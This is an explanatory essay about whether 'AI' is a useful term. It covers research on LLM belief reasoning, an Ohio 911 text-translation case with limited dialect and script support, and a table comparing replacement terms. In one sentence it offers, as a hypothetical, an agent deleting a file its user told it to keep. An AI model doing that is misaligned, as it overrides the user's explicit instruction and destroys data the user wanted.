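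Keller and Eisenmann think critics often dismiss machine understanding too quickly. Critics commonly argue that an LLM can only repeat memorised patterns because it learns only to predict text. Keller and Eisenmann reply that training a model on a simple goal can produce a complex method. For example, predicting the next line of an unfamiliar proof may require working out the proof. Researchers have also found artificial neurons in LLMs that respond to specific concepts, and connected groups of them that carry out multi-step reasoning.

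The evidence they review is mixed. One much-studied ability is recognising that someone else has a false belief. Suppose a person finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. A child who understands other people's beliefs will say that the person expects chocolate. In one study, a research assistant wrote 40 new puzzles similar to this one so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

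Another researcher made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often failed to account for the fact that the person would no longer hold a false belief. Later work found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated what a transparent bag lets someone see. The models seemed to have had more trouble working out what the person could see than reasoning about beliefs. All of these models are old by 2026 standards, so the results are little guide to what current ones get wrong. But they do show that researchers can usefully investigate whether the word "understands" fits.

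Some philosophers would apply the word "intelligence" less strictly. Daniel Dennett argued that it is reasonable to describe a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps predict its behavior. People already describe chess programs this way when they say the computer wants to protect its queen. John McCarthy, who named the field, said in 1979 that even a thermostat can have beliefs.

On that view, "our software understands your question" may be true, but a customer can't infer much from it, since even a thermostat would count as having beliefs. Describing what people use the software for, as Bender and Inie advise, would be more informative, even if they are wrong about what goes on inside it.

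### One word in an emergency

*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a case where vague language about AI could be dangerous. An emergency call centre in Ohio, serving a city of 900,000 people, had introduced an "AI-powered" translator for people who text 911. It supported 55 languages. Court, a linguist, and Downing, a social worker, visited in September 2025 with two colleagues, who tried it in Arabic and Nepali.

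The system was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in text messages. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The colleague who spoke Nepali wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Someone texting for help wouldn't see the translation or be told that a machine was producing it, so they couldn't correct a mistake.

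The staff had received no test results from the software company. Local publicity didn't help residents judge the service either. The centre prefers voice calls and already provides human interpreters for them, but one news report said that people could now text "instead of relying on language interpreters".

Court and colleagues list the belief that "AI" is a well-defined term among the misconceptions they often encounter. They argue that the word obscures the difference between a translation system and a chatbot, and encourages people to think that both have the same abilities and problems. The difference matters to buyers, who should ask different questions about each. The main worry with a chatbot may be that it invents facts or gives bad advice. Buyers of a translation system for emergencies need to know which dialects and scripts it can read, how it handles spelling mistakes and whether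 the sender can check the result.

The label "AI-powered" also made the translator harder for specialists to assess. Court and colleagues repeatedly tried to find out what kind of model it used but still weren't certain, and they write that the label limited what they could say about it. They call it "LLM-based" anyway, which shows that a more technical name isn't always more reliable.

The case doesn't prove that the word "AI" caused the problems. Court and colleagues don't report that anyone at the centre mistook the translator for a chatbot, or that anyone came to harm. A system sold as "machine translation" could have had the same faults, and the staff would still have needed test results. Many people also assume that if software supports a language, it handles that language well, whatever the software is called.

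A broad word can even be useful in a case like this. Ohio has a policy for how state bodies buy and use AI, but Court and colleagues found no equivalent for the city's departments. A city policy on "AI" would have covered the translator, which a policy on "chatbots" would have missed.

### Trying out the replacements

Critics have suggested many alternatives to "AI", some of them jokes. Bender and Hanna like "mathy maths" and "SALAMI", short for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences. These names remind readers to be sceptical, but they don't help people choose a product.

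Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender make the most detailed serious proposal for replacement terms. They studied scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts, and sorted the language that describes AI as if it were human into eight categories, from words for thinking and feeling to job titles such as "tutor". According to *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"* (Glessmer, 2026), they suggest replacing "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", "speech recognition" with "automatic transcription", and a chatbot's "answer" with "output".

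Other critics prefer narrower terms. The software developer Krycho writes in *Naming Policy* that he will say "large language models" and never "AI", because he thinks "intelligence" brings in centuries of claims about what it is to be human. Bender has recommended calling ChatGPT a "conversation simulator", according to GeekWire. Court and colleagues suggest "LLM chatbot" and "machine-generated translation".

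A simple way to compare these is to rewrite the same sentence, such as this hypothetical advertisement: "Our AI assistant understands your customers' questions and answers them in 40 languages."

| Proposed term | Rewritten sentence | What the reader gains | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation (Bender and Hanna) | "Our software automates replies to your customers' questions in 40 languages." | A reason to ask whose work it replaces | Any clue whether it writes replies or picks them from a script |
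| Probabilistic automation (Inie, Zukerman and Bender) | "You can use our probabilistic automation system to output text in 40 languages in response to your customers' text." | A hint that replies may vary or be wrong | Plain English, and the fact that customers are asking questions |
| Conversation simulator (Bender) | "Our conversation simulator produces replies to your customers in 40 languages." | A clear sign that no person is replying | The sense that a reply can have real effects, such as a refund |
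| Large language model (Krycho) | "Our large language model answers your customers' questions in 40 languages." | The name of the technology | A familiar word, and any mention of the software around the model |
| LLM chatbot, machine-generated translation (Court and colleagues) | "Our LLM chatbot answers your customers' questions in English, with machine-generated translation into 39 other languages." | The kind of product, and how it handles each language | Brevity |

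The last version is the most informative, partly because its writer has to find out whether the chatbot writes in each language itself or relies on a translation system, which the original sentence leaves open. A chatbot that writes directly in Nepali may fail in different ways from one that writes in English and has its reply translated. If this company's chatbot writes in all 40 languages itself, the last version would be false.

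"Probabilistic automation" is nearly as broad as "AI", since it covers most spam filters as well as chatbots, but far fewer people have heard of it. It also leaves out systems that follow fixed rules, such as traditional expert systems, so it can't replace "AI" as the name of the whole field. Inie, Zukerman and Bender argue that a better term would make the claims in scientific papers clearer and more realistic. Such a term may help specialists, who can learn a definition, but it is less likely to help someone reading an advertisement.

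Some replacements also build a judgement into the name. A June 2026 guide by Bender and Inie, published in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, suggests calling an AI agent a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". The term would be wrong for any agent that somebody had verified. Critics who object to companies putting praise into a name should be wary of building their own judgement into a replacement.

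Changing the verbs used to describe AI may be more useful than changing its name. Inie, Zukerman and Bender would replace "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT", which makes it clear who did what. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* explains why this can matter. Writing that a system "decided" to refuse someone a loan makes responsibility seem unclear, whereas writing that a bank set up and used a model with known weaknesses makes it much clearer.

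The same rule can hide facts about agents, though. If an agent deletes a file that its user told it to keep, "the user deleted the file with an agent" is misleading. An accurate report would say what the agent did, what the user had asked for and which company built the agent. Bender and Inie also prefer to say what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", but these are different facts, since a program can be very good at chess and not much good for anything else.

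There is little evidence yet that any of these changes would improve public understanding. Hou and colleagues found that removing human-like wording made no clear difference to people's views after one reading. Bender and Inie cite research showing that "artificial intelligence" sounds more competent to people than some technical terms. But Langer and colleagues found in experiments that people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence" to evaluate employees. A more technical name could therefore make people more comfortable with the kind of use the critics worry about.

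Glessmer, who works on university teaching, plans a smaller change. She will say "AI products" instead of "AI tools", as a reminder that companies sell them for profit. The company in the example could keep the word "AI" and publish how often its replies are right in each of the 40 languages, which would help its customers more than any new name.
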